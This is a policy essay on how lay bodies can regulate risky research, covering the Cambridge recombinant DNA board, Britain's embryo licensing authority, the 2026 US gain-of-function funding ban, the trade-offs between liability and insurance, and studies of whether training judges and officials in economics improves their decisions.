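Sullivan asked the board whether experiments at P3, the second-highest level of containment, might harm public health in the city. Much of its job was to examine procedures, such as how the universities would enforce their safety rules and respond to a fire. The board could hire consultants and ask for laboratory plans and for reports from the universities' own safety committees.

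According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, the board's members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported at the time that Vellucci proposed a complete ban and, when that failed, joined the other eight councillors in approving the board's plan.

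The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) turned the recommendations into law. It banned the most hazardous class of experiments and required P3 experiments to use a weakened host organism. Laboratories had to test the organisms they made for resistance to common antibiotics, try to find out whether any had survived in their workers' intestines, and report unusual illnesses. Each university safety committee needed a community member approved by the city's health board. A new city committee would review every project and visit the laboratories. The city could fine violators $200 a day or close the laboratory. Unlike the NIH Guidelines, these rules applied regardless of who funded the work. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reports that in 1981 the council passed further rules aimed mainly at private companies, and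 that only Vellucci opposed them.

Scientists on both sides praised the board. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* reports that George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, said the board had educated itself successfully and shown "sober judgement." Matthew Meselson, who chaired Harvard's biochemistry department and disagreed with Wald about the research, was also impressed. His one reservation was that requiring weakened organisms made the rules stricter than P3 work needed. Hayes replied that NIH might later move some riskier experiments down to P3, and that the precaution would be a small burden on researchers.

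This is good evidence that laypeople can learn enough to reach a decision that experts respect. It's weaker evidence that they decided correctly, since the dangers turned out much smaller than feared and almost any sensible rules would have looked good afterwards. The process also caused a delay, which The Economist's *One city's concern* put at seven months. The delay hurt MIT, which had some laboratories ready, more than Harvard, whose own would not be finished until May or June.

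### Embryo research in Britain

The Cambridge board met for a few months, but Britain has given outsiders a permanent role in governing fertility treatment and embryo research. In 1984 a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a licensing authority for both fields, chaired by someone from outside them. Parliament created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority in 1990.

The 1990 Act bars three groups from serving as chair or deputy chair: anyone who is or has been a doctor, anyone who has worked with eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body, and anyone who has helped to commission or fund such research. At least a third but no more than half of the other members must come from these groups, so outsiders always have a majority. The proposed American board for pathogen research would instead require its chair to be a distinguished life scientist. One specialist member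 of the British authority was Andy Greenfield, a developmental geneticist who also led a working group for the Nuffield Council on Bioethics.

It is a crime in Britain to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a license. A research license covers a particular project at a particular place for up to three years. The licensing authority sends applications to outside scientists for review and inspects the laboratory before a committee decides. The committee must be satisfied that the research serves a purpose listed in the law, such as understanding miscarriage or serious disease, and that the project needs embryos. Nobody may keep an embryo for research beyond 14 days.

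In 2016 the committee allowed Kathy Niakan's team at the Francis Crick Institute in London to edit genes in human embryos, but only after a separate ethics committee had approved the work.

Members who have never studied embryology can check whether a laboratory respects the 14-day limit or whether donors gave their consent, but they need the reviewers to tell them whether animal cells would do instead of embryos. The arrangement also works partly because Parliament had settled the hardest moral questions first and because embryo research seldom endangers bystanders. The authority's long existence shows that a lay majority can run a technical licensing system, but not whether such a majority would recognize a dangerous virus.

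### What procedure can miss

A good procedure can still give the wrong answer. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, told The Harvard Crimson that the Cambridge debate almost entirely ignored bioterrorism. The board heard 75 hours of testimony but could still miss a risk that hardly anybody was discussing. The reverse also happens. CERN chose its assessors poorly, yet its collider has operated since 2010 without any sign of the feared disaster.

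An expert's estimate of a tiny risk is only as good as the argument behind it. Johnson thinks a judge can use the procedure to estimate how likely that argument is to fail, though he doesn't claim that his method finds the truth. Scientists may find this approach unfair and ask the judge to point out the mistake. Johnson accepts that reply when one physicist gives it to another, but not when it is given to people who would share the danger and can't check the work.

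A second objection is that anybody could delay good research by suing. Johnson takes this seriously, writing that judges who stopped every experiment they could not understand would become "marionettes" of frivolous plaintiffs. But if judges always refuse to review such experiments, no one can challenge a decision on which a scientific community agrees, however much is at stake. He also rejects the argument that scientists might be wrong now because they have been wrong before, since that reasoning would stop all research.

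His own tests may not be selective enough, because almost every ambitious experiment involves new theory, a close community and a lot of money already spent. The tests that separate one project from another are mostly the plainer ones, such as who paid the assessors and whether they answered their critics. A judge could add the German court's requirement and make plaintiffs first explain how the harm would come about. That would stop many cranks, though it might not have stopped Wagner and Sancho.

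The hardest objection to answer is that lay panels learn what they know from the experts they are judging. Hayes said that the Cambridge board took its extra precautions from other groups' reports, and the rule about weakened organisms came from a study at the University of Michigan. Johnson relies on a court's power to make both sides hand over documents and answer hostile questions. That power works best when some experts are willing to help the other side. The Cambridge board could test Wald's and Meselson's arguments against each other, but the collider had few critics, and most particle physicists didn't take them seriously.

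## Use bans, liability and insurance, which ask less of the regulator

Even a lay panel that judges only the procedure has to decide on each experiment. Some people argue that a regulator who judges cases badly should judge fewer of them. A ban settles a whole class of experiments in advance. Under liability, the laboratory decides whether to run an experiment and pays for any harm that results. With compulsory insurance, the laboratory pays for the risk beforehand, at a price an insurer sets.

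### When a blunt rule beats a careful review

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared fixed rules with case-by-case judgement in a 1992 article, *Rules Versus Standards*. A rule takes more work to write, because somebody has to think through the cases in advance, but it is easier to apply. Rules therefore suit situations that come up often. Dangerous experiments are rare and differ from one another, so by this reasoning they seem poorly suited to a fixed rule. The better argument for a ban is that an ill-informed regulator would make too many serious mistakes if it judged each experiment individually.

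That argument works in a hypothetical case where scientists propose 100 experiments of a certain kind, one of which would cause $10 billion of harm while each of the other 99 would bring $20 million of benefits. Allowing them all would cause $10 billion of harm, while banning them all would give up about $2 billion of benefits.

A good reviewer can do better than either. If the reviewer stops the dangerous experiment nine times out of ten and wrongly refuses a tenth of the harmless ones, the expected cost is $1.2 billion, of which $1 billion comes from the missed danger and $0.2 billion from lost benefits. A reviewer who tosses a coin has an expected cost of about $6 billion, three times that of the ban. If a tenth of the harmless experiments are wrongly refused, review beats the ban only when the reviewer catches the dangerous one more than about 82 percent of the time.

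The ban looks good here because it covers a small class of experiments. If a looser definition covered 1,000 experiments, with still only one dangerous, the ban would give up about $20 billion in benefits to prevent $10 billion of harm, and the regulator would do better to allow them all. Someone therefore has to know enough biology to define the smaller class.

### What the American ban covers

The U.S. Government dated its Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research July 20, 2026, and released it on July 28. The policy ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which means work with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

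- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life
- weakening the body's immune response to it, or a vaccine's effect
- making it resist drugs or other treatments, or escape detection
- making it hardier, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
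- creating or reviving an agent that is extinct or eradicated

The work must also be capable of seriously damaging society, for example by overwhelming hospitals with patients. A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could lead to one of the seven outcomes and to such damage. Agencies may fund this work once the new federal review body has recommended that it falls outside the ban.

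Scientists have to identify such work first, and their duty continues after they receive the grant. If an experiment starts to seem as if it may fall under the ban, the scientist must stop at once and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. Failing to recognize and report such an unexpected result can bring the same penalties as a false declaration, including the funding bar of up to five years.

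Grant terms must also state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay under the False Claims Act. Under that law, an employee who knows that a laboratory lied to obtain federal money can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. This may be the policy's cleverest feature for a regulator that lacks expertise, because it rewards people who already know what happened for coming forward.

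The scientist and the institution's review body together write the risk-benefit assessment and a plan to keep the experiment outside the ban. So the local reviewers help prepare the case that the federal body will judge. The federal body usually has 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases.

The ban applies only to federal money. But institutions that receive federal life-science funding must report once a year on any dangerous or potentially dangerous research they do with other money.

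| Deadline, counted from July 20 | What is due |
|---|---|
| October 18, 2026 (90 days) | Funding agencies set up the federal review body |
| November 17, 2026 (120 days) | Agencies issue guidance to institutions, and officials draw up lists of foreign entities of concern |
| January 16, 2027 (180 days) | Institutions set up local review bodies and training, and agencies add the new terms to grants and contracts |

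Little of this seems to be in operation. According to NIH's notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects the agency paused in 2025 can go forward for review only when both the guidance and the federal review body are in place. The newest entry in *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's running list of regulatory changes, is dated November 16. At that point the policy was still on the school's watchlist and the flagged research was still on hold. The guidance was due the next day, but NIH appears not to have issued it as of early December. Agencies might argue that they are not late, since one passage of the policy gives them 120 days for guidance and another gives them 180.

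### Why scientists cannot tell what is banned

The government argues that the benefits of some research never outweigh its risks. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) adds that work with biological agents can be inherently risky even with strong safeguards. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that he also listed three principles behind the policy: some categories of research are too risky to pursue, everyone in biomedical research must watch for risks, and the government will hold them accountable for doing so. If the first principle is right, reviewing projects in those categories one at a time has no benefit, because all of them should be rejected.

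ASM (2026), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, supports strong oversight but objects that shutting down research in such broadly defined areas would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. It also finds the line between "dangerous" and "potential" dangerous research unclear. ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training. He told CIDRAP's infectious-disease news service, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that prohibiting research meant to detect and treat illness is itself a risk. Many of ASM's members study microbes for a living, so one would expect it to resist a ban.

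The same complaint is harder to discount when it comes from Marc Lipsitch, who has campaigned for tighter control of these experiments for years. In May 2025 he cautiously welcomed the executive order that led to the policy, as the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported. But when the policy appeared, he said that the ways agencies might apply it "range from too permissive to too restrictive," according to Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, a report for *Science*. The Chinese translation of that report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), also includes biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall's point that researchers cannot always predict an experiment's result, which is why they do the experiment. A scientist could therefore lose five years of funding for failing to recognize a result that nobody foresaw.

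The wording gives them good reason to worry. An outcome counts as a real possibility if people with relevant expertise would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood," but not if they would consider it possible but highly unlikely. The U.S. Government puts no number on either phrase, and two virologists could easily disagree in good faith about which one describes a 1 in 50 chance. A footnote says that benefits for medicines and vaccines should be weighed against the possible harm, which adds cost-benefit analysis to what is supposed to be a flat ban. Research in the "potential" category is allowed after review, yet the policy also says that a risk mitigation plan cannot be used to allow it.

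NIH's pause in 2025 shows what can happen when officials apply a broad definition without much expert judgement. The executive order used nearly the same list of outcomes. By July, NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. Twelve of these were classed as making an agent resistant to treatment. Most of the suspended tuberculosis studies used common techniques to find the genes that let the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system.

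The group cites a *Washington Post* report that NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the agency's reviewers had considered safe. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces a post in which NIH says staff were supposed to list every project that might meet the definition, but "inappropriately made an assessment" of which ones did and shortened the list. According to the post, Memoli then ordered them to submit the full list.

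That instruction was defensible for a short pause, even though it told staff not to make the assessment, which was the part of the job that required expertise. A drug-resistant strain would be worse than an ordinary one if it escaped, and officials could sort out the harmless projects later. But the pause was still in force sixteen months later. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can usually cure it, so scientists do not normally regard it as a likely source of a dangerous new epidemic. According to 虎嗅网, NIH also stopped some projects that did not use pathogens directly but studied antibodies against deadly viruses.

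Other parts of the policy are much easier to apply. An official can tell whether a laboratory is in a country on the government's list without knowing any virology. Research done purely on a computer is generally outside the ban, even if it produces a design for a new organism. These rules are crude, though. A harmless project in a listed country loses its funding, and a dangerous design may be fundable until somebody proposes to build it. The Congressional Research Service mentions another fairly simple option, allowing gain-of-function work only in laboratories that meet set standards for their construction and operation. Inspectors could check most of those standards without understanding the experiment, but the standards would not prevent misuse of the results.

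The older federal approach also relied more on lists. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the new policy replaces a limited list of regulated pathogens with a definition based on what the research might lead to. A list is easy to check but misses any microbe left off it. The new definition catches those microbes, but applying it takes much more knowledge, so it is poorly suited to a ban chosen because the regulator lacks expertise.

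Agency guidance could still solve much of this problem by giving examples of experiments that are banned, reviewable or exempt. Experts would have to write those examples and update them as techniques change. Because they would do so before knowing whose application was at stake, they might be somewhat more impartial than experts who review a colleague's proposal.

### Liability leaves the decision with the laboratory

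Federal funding rules leave out much private research, but ordinary injury law applies no matter who pays for it, as the lawyers at Asilomar pointed out.

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, a 1984 article by the economist Steven Shavell, explains when liability works better than regulation. Liability's main advantage is that it uses the injurer's knowledge. A laboratory that must pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to compare each precaution's cost with the accidents it would prevent, so the regulator doesn't have to. A regulator who knows less than the laboratory will demand too much of some laboratories and too little of others. Liability also tends to be cheaper to administer, because courts get involved only when something has gone wrong.

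Courts still need some expertise. In a negligence case they must decide whether the laboratory took reasonable care, which again means weighing the testimony of experts who disagree. Under strict liability, the laboratory pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so the court has to decide only whether the laboratory caused the harm and how large the harm was.

Shavell identified two conditions that make liability fail, and both are likely in a catastrophe. The first is that the injurer cannot pay. Suppose a laboratory is worth $100 million and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would cost other people $10 billion. The expected harm is

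$10 billion × 1/1,000 = $10 million a year

Better containment would cost $2 million a year and halve the chance of an accident. It would prevent $5 million of expected harm a year, so the laboratory should install it. But the owners cannot lose more than the $100 million they have, so their own expected loss is only $100,000 a year, and better containment would reduce it by $50,000. If they thought only about money, they would not install it. They would also keep running research that earned them $1 million a year, although its expected harm to other people was $10 million a year.

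Real laboratories have other reasons to be careful, since their own staff would probably be infected first. A rich university also has more than $100 million to lose. But it might respond to liability by moving the riskiest work into a small separate company.

The second condition is that nobody can successfully sue. People still disagree about whether the virus that causes Covid-19 came from a laboratory or from animals, and a court would need an answer before it could make anyone pay. If the victims in the example had only an even chance of proving where the outbreak started, the laboratory's expected loss would fall to $50,000 a year, and better containment would save it $25,000. Liability for misuse is even harder to establish, because a terrorist who follows a published method may be impossible to find, and the scientist who published it can argue that someone else committed the crime.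 Nobody would be left to sue after a disaster that killed everyone, and some laboratories have legal immunity, as CERN does in Switzerland.

Shavell thought that society should often use both regulation and liability. Rules would set a minimum, and the threat of a lawsuit would encourage people to do more where they know it would help. He therefore argued that following the rules should not automatically protect anyone from being sued. For research that could cause a catastrophe, though, society has to rely mainly on the rules, so the regulator needs the expertise that liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

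### What insurance adds

Compulsory insurance deals with the first of Shavell's problems by making sure that money is available. It has to be compulsory because the laboratory in the example would never buy enough. Full cover would cost at least $10 million a year to protect the owners against an expected loss of only $100,000.

The laboratory's incentives change if the law requires it to carry insurance and the insurer knows the risk. The table assumes that the premium equals the insurer's expected payout. With $1 billion of cover, the laboratory could still lose its own $100 million if its liability exceeded the cover.

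| Arrangement | Laboratory's annual expected cost | Saving if it halves the risk | Would it pay $2 million for better containment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $100,000 | $50,000 | No |
| $1 billion of cover | $1.1 million | $550,000 | No |
| $10 billion of cover | $10 million | $5 million | Yes |

The law would have to require about $4 billion of insurance before the better containment paid for itself. A modest requirement would compensate some victims without making the laboratory much safer. With full cover, research earning only $1 million a year would become unprofitable and probably stop, without any official having to forbid it.

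Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie proposed a version of this for science funding in their 2017 paper *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*. The cost of a risky project would include a price for the danger to the public, set by either an official risk assessment or compulsory liability insurance. Funders would then compare the project's scientific merit with its full cost, as they do for any other grant. Somebody would still have to estimate the danger, but the regulator would not have to compare the value of knowledge with the danger of a pandemic, which Posner could do in his calculation only by guessing.

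Insurers are good at pricing risk and judging safeguards when accidents are common. They can tell from records of thousands of warehouse fires which sprinklers reduce the damage. They have no such record for a newly modified virus. If experts' estimates of an accident range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 a year, a fair premium for $10 billion of cover could be anywhere from $100 million to $100,000. Like the regulator, an insurer also knows less than the laboratory about which safeguards staff actually follow. If the insurer cannot see whether a laboratory follows them, it cannot lower the premium for one that does, so the premium gives laboratories no incentive to take care.

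An insurer has a stronger reason than most officials to find out how dangerous an experiment is, since it loses its own money if it sets the price too low. It can send inspectors and hire specialists who do not depend on the applicant. It also loses business if it exaggerates the danger, whereas an official who refuses a safe experiment seldom suffers for it. But in a small field, an insurer will find no more independent experts than a government would. And a pandemic could cost trillions of dollars and bankrupt the insurer, so it too would have little reason to worry about losses beyond what it could pay.

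Many insurers would probably refuse to cover the most extreme risks at any price. Compulsory insurance would then become a ban, perhaps because nobody could calculate the risk rather than because it was high. In the 1950s, private insurers in the United States would not cover the full cost of a severe nuclear reactor accident, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped the industry's liability and put public money behind part of it. A government that did the same for pathogen research would have to decide what to charge each laboratory, and would need expert advice on how dangerous the work was.

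## Does training in quantitative reasoning improve decisions?

Bans and insurance reduce the number of experiments a regulator has to judge, but somebody still has to decide whether a harmful result is "highly unlikely" or a premium is fair. Posner wanted to teach the people who make these decisions to reason with numbers. Such training may leave them knowing more without changing their decisions. It may also change their decisions without improving them, for example by making a judge stricter with every experiment, safe or dangerous. Researchers have good evidence that training increases knowledge, some evidence that it changes decisions, and very little evidence that it improves them.

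### What judges know

*Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001), the source of the best-known figures on judges' scientific literacy, surveyed a representative random sample of 400 state court judges about the *Daubert* factors for expert evidence. Only 5 percent clearly understood falsifiability (the idea that a scientific claim must be open to being proved wrong), and only 4 percent clearly understood error rate (how often a method gives a wrong answer). Yet the judges overwhelmingly supported their role in keeping bad science out of court. They gave more weight to whether other scientists accept a method, which a judge can find out without understanding the method.

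The survey is 25 years old, and it may have understated judges' ability, since someone can use an idea sensibly without being able to explain it to an interviewer. Meixner and Seidman Diamond (2014), in *The Hidden Daubert Factor*, studied what judges wrote in 208 federal cases and found that they often examined an expert's method in detail instead of relying on peer review or general acceptance. The judges wrote more about how the method might go wrong than about any other *Daubert* factor, usually without using the term "error rate", and this analysis predicted whether they admitted the evidence. These findings are encouraging about judges' effort, but a detailed analysis can still be mistaken. Federal judges may also differ from the state judges in the earlier survey.

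*Judges and Forensic Science Education* (2025), from CSAFE, a publicly funded research center at Iowa State University, summarizes a survey of 164 judges from 39 states about forensic science, such as DNA and bite-mark evidence. On average, the judges seemed to underestimate how often most forensic methods fail, though by much less than lay people or lawyers do. Only 29.6 percent had received more than a week of training in the subject. Those with more training said they excluded a higher share of forensic evidence, but they may have been more skeptical before they sought it. All the judges had also attended programs at the National Judicial College, so they were probably more interested in education than most judges. CSAFE says the effect of additional training is unknown.

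Law schools are unlikely to solve the problem through admissions. According to Faigman, few applicants in 2023 had STEM degrees, while more than 50,000 had majored in the arts, humanities or social sciences. The gap in quantitative skill is probably smaller than the gap in degrees, because many economics and psychology students learn more statistics than some biologists do.

### Whether scientific training helps judges notice bad research

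Surveys show what judges can explain, but not whether they would catch a flawed study. Kovera and McAuliff (2000), in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*, tested this with an experiment. Judges read about research that a psychologist wanted to present as expert evidence. Some read about a valid study. Others read a version with one of three flaws:

- It had no control group, so there was nothing to compare the results with.
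- It contained a confound, meaning that a second factor had changed along with the one under study. (If a laboratory installs new air filters in the same month that it hires a safety officer, nobody can tell which of them reduced accidents.)
- The experimenters' expectations might have influenced the results.

Seventeen percent of the judges said they would admit the evidence. Neither the quality of the study nor whether a peer-reviewed journal had published it affected that percentage.

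Judges who already had scientific training rated the valid study higher and the confounded study lower than untrained judges did. But they were no better at judging the study without a control group or the one with possible experimenter bias. This is odd, because a missing control group is about the most elementary flaw a study can have. The training seems to have given judges a few specific skills rather than a general ability to recognize bad research. The researchers did not assign the training, so even those skills may reflect the kind of person who studies science before becoming a judge.

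The experiment also shows that better knowledge does not always lead to better decisions. Trained judges rated some of the studies more accurately, but the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* reports that research quality did not affect judges' decisions about admitting the evidence. Judges were more willing to admit a study if they thought it valid, so judging validity more accurately could in principle lead to better rulings, but the effect was too weak to show in this experiment.

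In a later experiment, Chorn and Kovera (2019) varied whether the test an expert used to measure a student's intelligence was reliable, and judges tended to allow the testimony either way. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* describes the judges, lawyers and mock jurors in that research as largely insensitive to scientific quality.

*Current state*, a review of research on DNA evidence, cites work by de Roo and colleagues in which judges and lawyers struggled to recognize flawed forensic reports and examined reports from well-known institutions less closely. Reputation may also make regulators less likely to notice flaws in the safety assessment of a dangerous experiment, because the assessment will usually come from a well-known institution.

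### The course that almost half of federal judges took

The largest study of training concerns the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges, which the legal scholar Henry Manne founded in 1976. The institute taught judges an intensive two-week course in economics with some basic statistics. Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson were among the teachers. Businesses and conservative foundations paid much of the cost. Ruth Bader Ginsburg thanked the organizers for "lifting the veil on such mysteries as regression analyses."

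The course's popularity gives some reason to doubt Faigman's pessimism about training judges. From 1977 until the late 1980s, more judges wanted to attend than there were places, including appointees of both parties, and by 1990 about 40 percent of federal judges had attended. The organizers helped attract them by paying for a beachside hotel and inviting their families.

Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, asked what the course did to these judges' work. Simply comparing judges who attended with judges who never did would be misleading, because the two groups already differed. They instead compared each judge's decisions before and after the course, then subtracted the change over the same period among colleagues who attended in other years. In simplified form, the model is

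vote = judge's usual tendency + court's tendency that year + effect of having attended + chance

Suppose Judge A attends the course in 1980 and votes against government agencies in 40 percent of cases before it and 58 percent afterwards. Judge B, on the same court, does not attend until 1986, and over the same years B's rate rises from 44 to 46 percent. A's rate rises by 18 points and B's by 2, so the estimated effect is 16 points. Courts assign cases more or less at random, so A and B should have seen similar ones. Places on the course went to whoever applied first, so the year a judge attended was partly luck.

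Ash and colleagues applied this method to about 200,000 appeals court cases and a million criminal sentences. The table gives the main estimates from their 2024 manuscript.

| Outcome | Change after the course | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language in appeals court opinions | Up 0.3 standard deviations, and about 0.5 in the early years | Fades over time |
| Votes against labor and environmental agencies | Up about 16 percentage points | Some analyses show judges already moving this way before they attended |
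| Chance of a prison sentence | Up about 6 percentage points | A trend that began before the course could explain part of it |
| Length of sentences | Up about 20 percent | Depends more on the statistical method |

The study is good evidence that a short course can change what judges decide, but the size of the effect is less certain. The earlier movement against agencies disappears under small changes to the analysis, but the effect on those votes also disappears if the analysis gives equal weight to each case instead of each judge's year. For conservative votes in economic cases more broadly, the estimates range from 5 to 30 percentage points. The method mainly captures short-term effects on judges who chose to attend at some point, and it doesn't show how the course would affect judges who didn't want to go.

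It is harder to say whether the decisions were better. In sentencing, for example, economics gives no clear advice, and the course did not emphasize criminal law. An economist might favor long sentences because they deter crime, or fines because prison is expensive and stops people from working. Votes against agencies are also hard to judge. In 1993 E. Grady Jolly, an appeals judge who had taken the course and praised it, rejected a decision by the Environmental Protection Agency as "arbitrary and capricious." The agency wanted companies to pay for a new water supply after groundwater was polluted. Whether readers consider the ruling an improvement will depend on whether they worry more about agencies overspending or about groundwater.

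There is also little sign that the judges became more numerate. Ash and colleagues found no increase in statistical language after the course, and possibly a decrease. The judges seem to have learned to think about incentives and efficiency, but not to use data more. Posner's collider exercise requires quantitative skills, which the course apparently improved least.

### Fewer appeals in simpler cases

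Baye and Wright (2011) tried to measure the quality of decisions in antitrust, the field Posner held up as his model. They compared decisions made from 1996 to 2006 by judges with and without basic training in economics. Parties were less likely to appeal the trained judges' decisions, but this advantage appeared in simpler cases, with no clear benefit in cases involving complex economic evidence. Baye and Wright concluded that some antitrust cases are too complicated for generalist judges.

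Given this result, basic training may help judges least with risky research, where a regulator needs it most, because a dispute about a new virus or a collider is more like a complex case than a simple one.

An appeal rate is also an imperfect measure of quality, because a party decides whether to appeal by guessing what the higher court will do. By the late 1990s, about half of federal appeals cases had at least one Manne graduate on the panel. A losing party may have accepted a trained judge's ruling because it was sound, or because the appeals judges had taken the same course and were likely to agree with it. In the second case, fewer appeals would show that judges had come to think alike. Ash and colleagues also used citations as a sign of quality, and found that later judges did not cite trained judges' opinions more often.

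A 2017 study by Azgad-Tromer and Talley looked at utility regulators rather than judges. After a training program in finance, the regulators set prices closer to what standard financial theory recommends. This is nearer to evidence of better decisions, because their prices can be compared with the theory's recommendation. But there is no comparable theory of how much danger the public should accept from a virology experiment.

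### Econometrics for Pakistani officials

*Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2021) gives much stronger evidence about the effects of training than the Manne study, because the researchers assigned training by lottery, whereas the judges in the Manne study chose whether and when to attend. It took place at an elite academy in Pakistan for new senior officials, whom the paper calls deputy ministers. About 15,000 people take the academy's entrance exam each year, and about 200 pass.

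Econometrics is the use of statistics to study economic questions, above all whether one thing causes another. Officials in the trained group received *Mastering 'Metrics*, an introductory textbook on the subject. The control group received *Mindsight*, a self-help book. Both groups wrote two essays on their book, watched a lecture by one of its authors and discussed the book in a workshop, and both could win prizes of up to $150. Any difference between the groups should therefore reflect what the officials studied rather than the attention or the prizes. Each official first said which book they preferred, and the lottery then gave them better odds of getting it. The researchers accounted for that preference in their analysis.

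Months after the training, the trained officials scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher than the control group in the academy's research methods assessment and 0.5 higher in public policy. A gain of 0.8 would put an average official ahead of roughly 79 percent of the control group. The academy would have run these assessments without the study, so officials had no reason to tailor their answers to the researchers. Scores for teamwork did not change.

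Training also changed which evidence the officials wanted. Mehmood and colleagues asked the officials how much public money they would spend on different kinds of information about deworming schoolchildren. Trained officials offered about $5,000 to $8,500 more than the control group for the results of a randomized trial, and about a third less for correlational data. Training didn't change how much they would pay for a senior official's advice.

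The officials then read a message recommending school computer labs and chose between the labs and deworming for a town in Balochistan. Next they learned that, in a randomized trial, people dewormed as children were earning 13 percent more per hour up to 20 years later. The share of trained officials choosing deworming rose from 40 to 80 percent, while the control group hardly reacted. The increase came from trained officials who had expected a smaller benefit, which makes sense because the finding gave the others no new reason to prefer deworming.

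In conference slides, Mehmood, Chen and Naseer (2023) added results from the officials' real work. A year after the training, trained officials were twice as likely to recommend money for deworming and recommended three times as much. Their recommendations on two other policies, for which they had received no trial evidence, did not change.

So these officials knew more and decided differently, including in their jobs. This doesn't show that they decided better, because the researchers had chosen both the evidence and the policy it supported. The evidence came from a trial in Kenya, and health researchers have argued for years about how much mass deworming achieves. An official who asked whether worms were as common in Balochistan would have shown better judgement than one who switched at once, but Mehmood and colleagues did not measure whether any official asked this.

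The effects are also surprisingly large for a textbook, two essays and a workshop. Researchers often register a trial before it starts so that they can't pick the most favorable outcomes later. The registry entry by Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (2022) dates from December 2022, more than a year after the listed end of the training, and the data are not public. The results may still be right, but other researchers need to repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the exact figures.

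A second trial might come closer to measuring whether training improves decisions. In it, 230 Pakistani tax officers received either econometrics or unrelated training. Each also received a summary of research on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. For half the officers, the summary described a randomized trial, and for the rest it described research that showed only a correlation. The main outcomes were how many reminders an officer sent and how much tax came in. Officers cannot raise the amount collected just by repeating what the course taught. As of January 2023, Mehmood and colleagues had collected the data but not yet analyzed them.

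Officials may not always need a course to use evidence. In an experiment in Brazil by Hjort and colleagues (2021), mayors changed their policies after researchers told them about relevant findings. The control group in Pakistan barely responded to similar news, and it isn't clear why. But if a clear briefing is sometimes enough, it would be much cheaper than training every official who might need to read a risk assessment.

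Two newer trials gave officials short courses and used tests to measure the effect. *Training Minds, Shaping Policies* (2026) evaluates an online course in behavioral economics for officials in Latin America and the Caribbean. The researchers randomly chose whether each participant took a seven-question test before or after the course, and those who took it afterwards scored 0.87 standard deviations higher. Kayani and Shah (2026), in *Strengthening Judicial Independence*, used a similar design with about 180 Pakistani judges, who received four hours of training in economic reasoning. They report a significant improvement in "judicial rationality", measured by a multiple-choice test, in at least one of their statistical models. This is weak support for their advice to put such training in every judicial academy, because researchers who try several models may find an effect in one by chance.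 In both trials, the gains could partly reflect familiarity with material the participants had just been taught, and neither trial measured the decisions they went on to make at work.

### When a course passes on its teachers' views

If training changes decisions, whoever designs the course gains some influence over those decisions. Critics of the Manne program have worried about this since its early years. Manne wrote to eleven large corporations asking for money and stressed what the course could mean for antitrust law. Ten of them soon sent $10,000 each. Economists of different political views taught the judges, but George Priest, who often taught there himself, wrote that Manne kept the liberals to safe subjects such as supply and demand.

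The sentencing results may partly reflect one teacher's opinions. Friedman used to open his lectures by arguing for the legalization of recreational drugs. After the course, judges became about 8 percentage points more likely to send people to prison for non-drug crimes, but the increase for drug crimes was half as large and could have been due to chance. The difference between the two increases could also be due to chance, so it is weak evidence at best that his opinions influenced the judges.

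Manne's defenders can fairly reply that the course taught mainstream economics. Ash and colleagues agree, and they think this is partly why it worked, because judges are professional skeptics who would have seen through crude advocacy but trusted economists with academic reputations to protect. By their most cautious estimate, the course changed about 9 percent of the votes that it could have made more conservative. They compare this with an estimate of 11.6 percent for the effect of Fox News on Republican voting. A course can therefore teach respectable content and still push decisions in one direction through its choice of topics and teachers.

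Virologists are the obvious people to teach regulators about pathogens, but their students might come away believing that the usual precautions are enough. A course taught by campaigners for tighter control could lead the same students to overestimate the risk of a pandemic when they review applications. Teaching general methods instead of conclusions about particular experiments should reduce this problem but may not eliminate it, because even a general method such as supply and demand can influence students' views.

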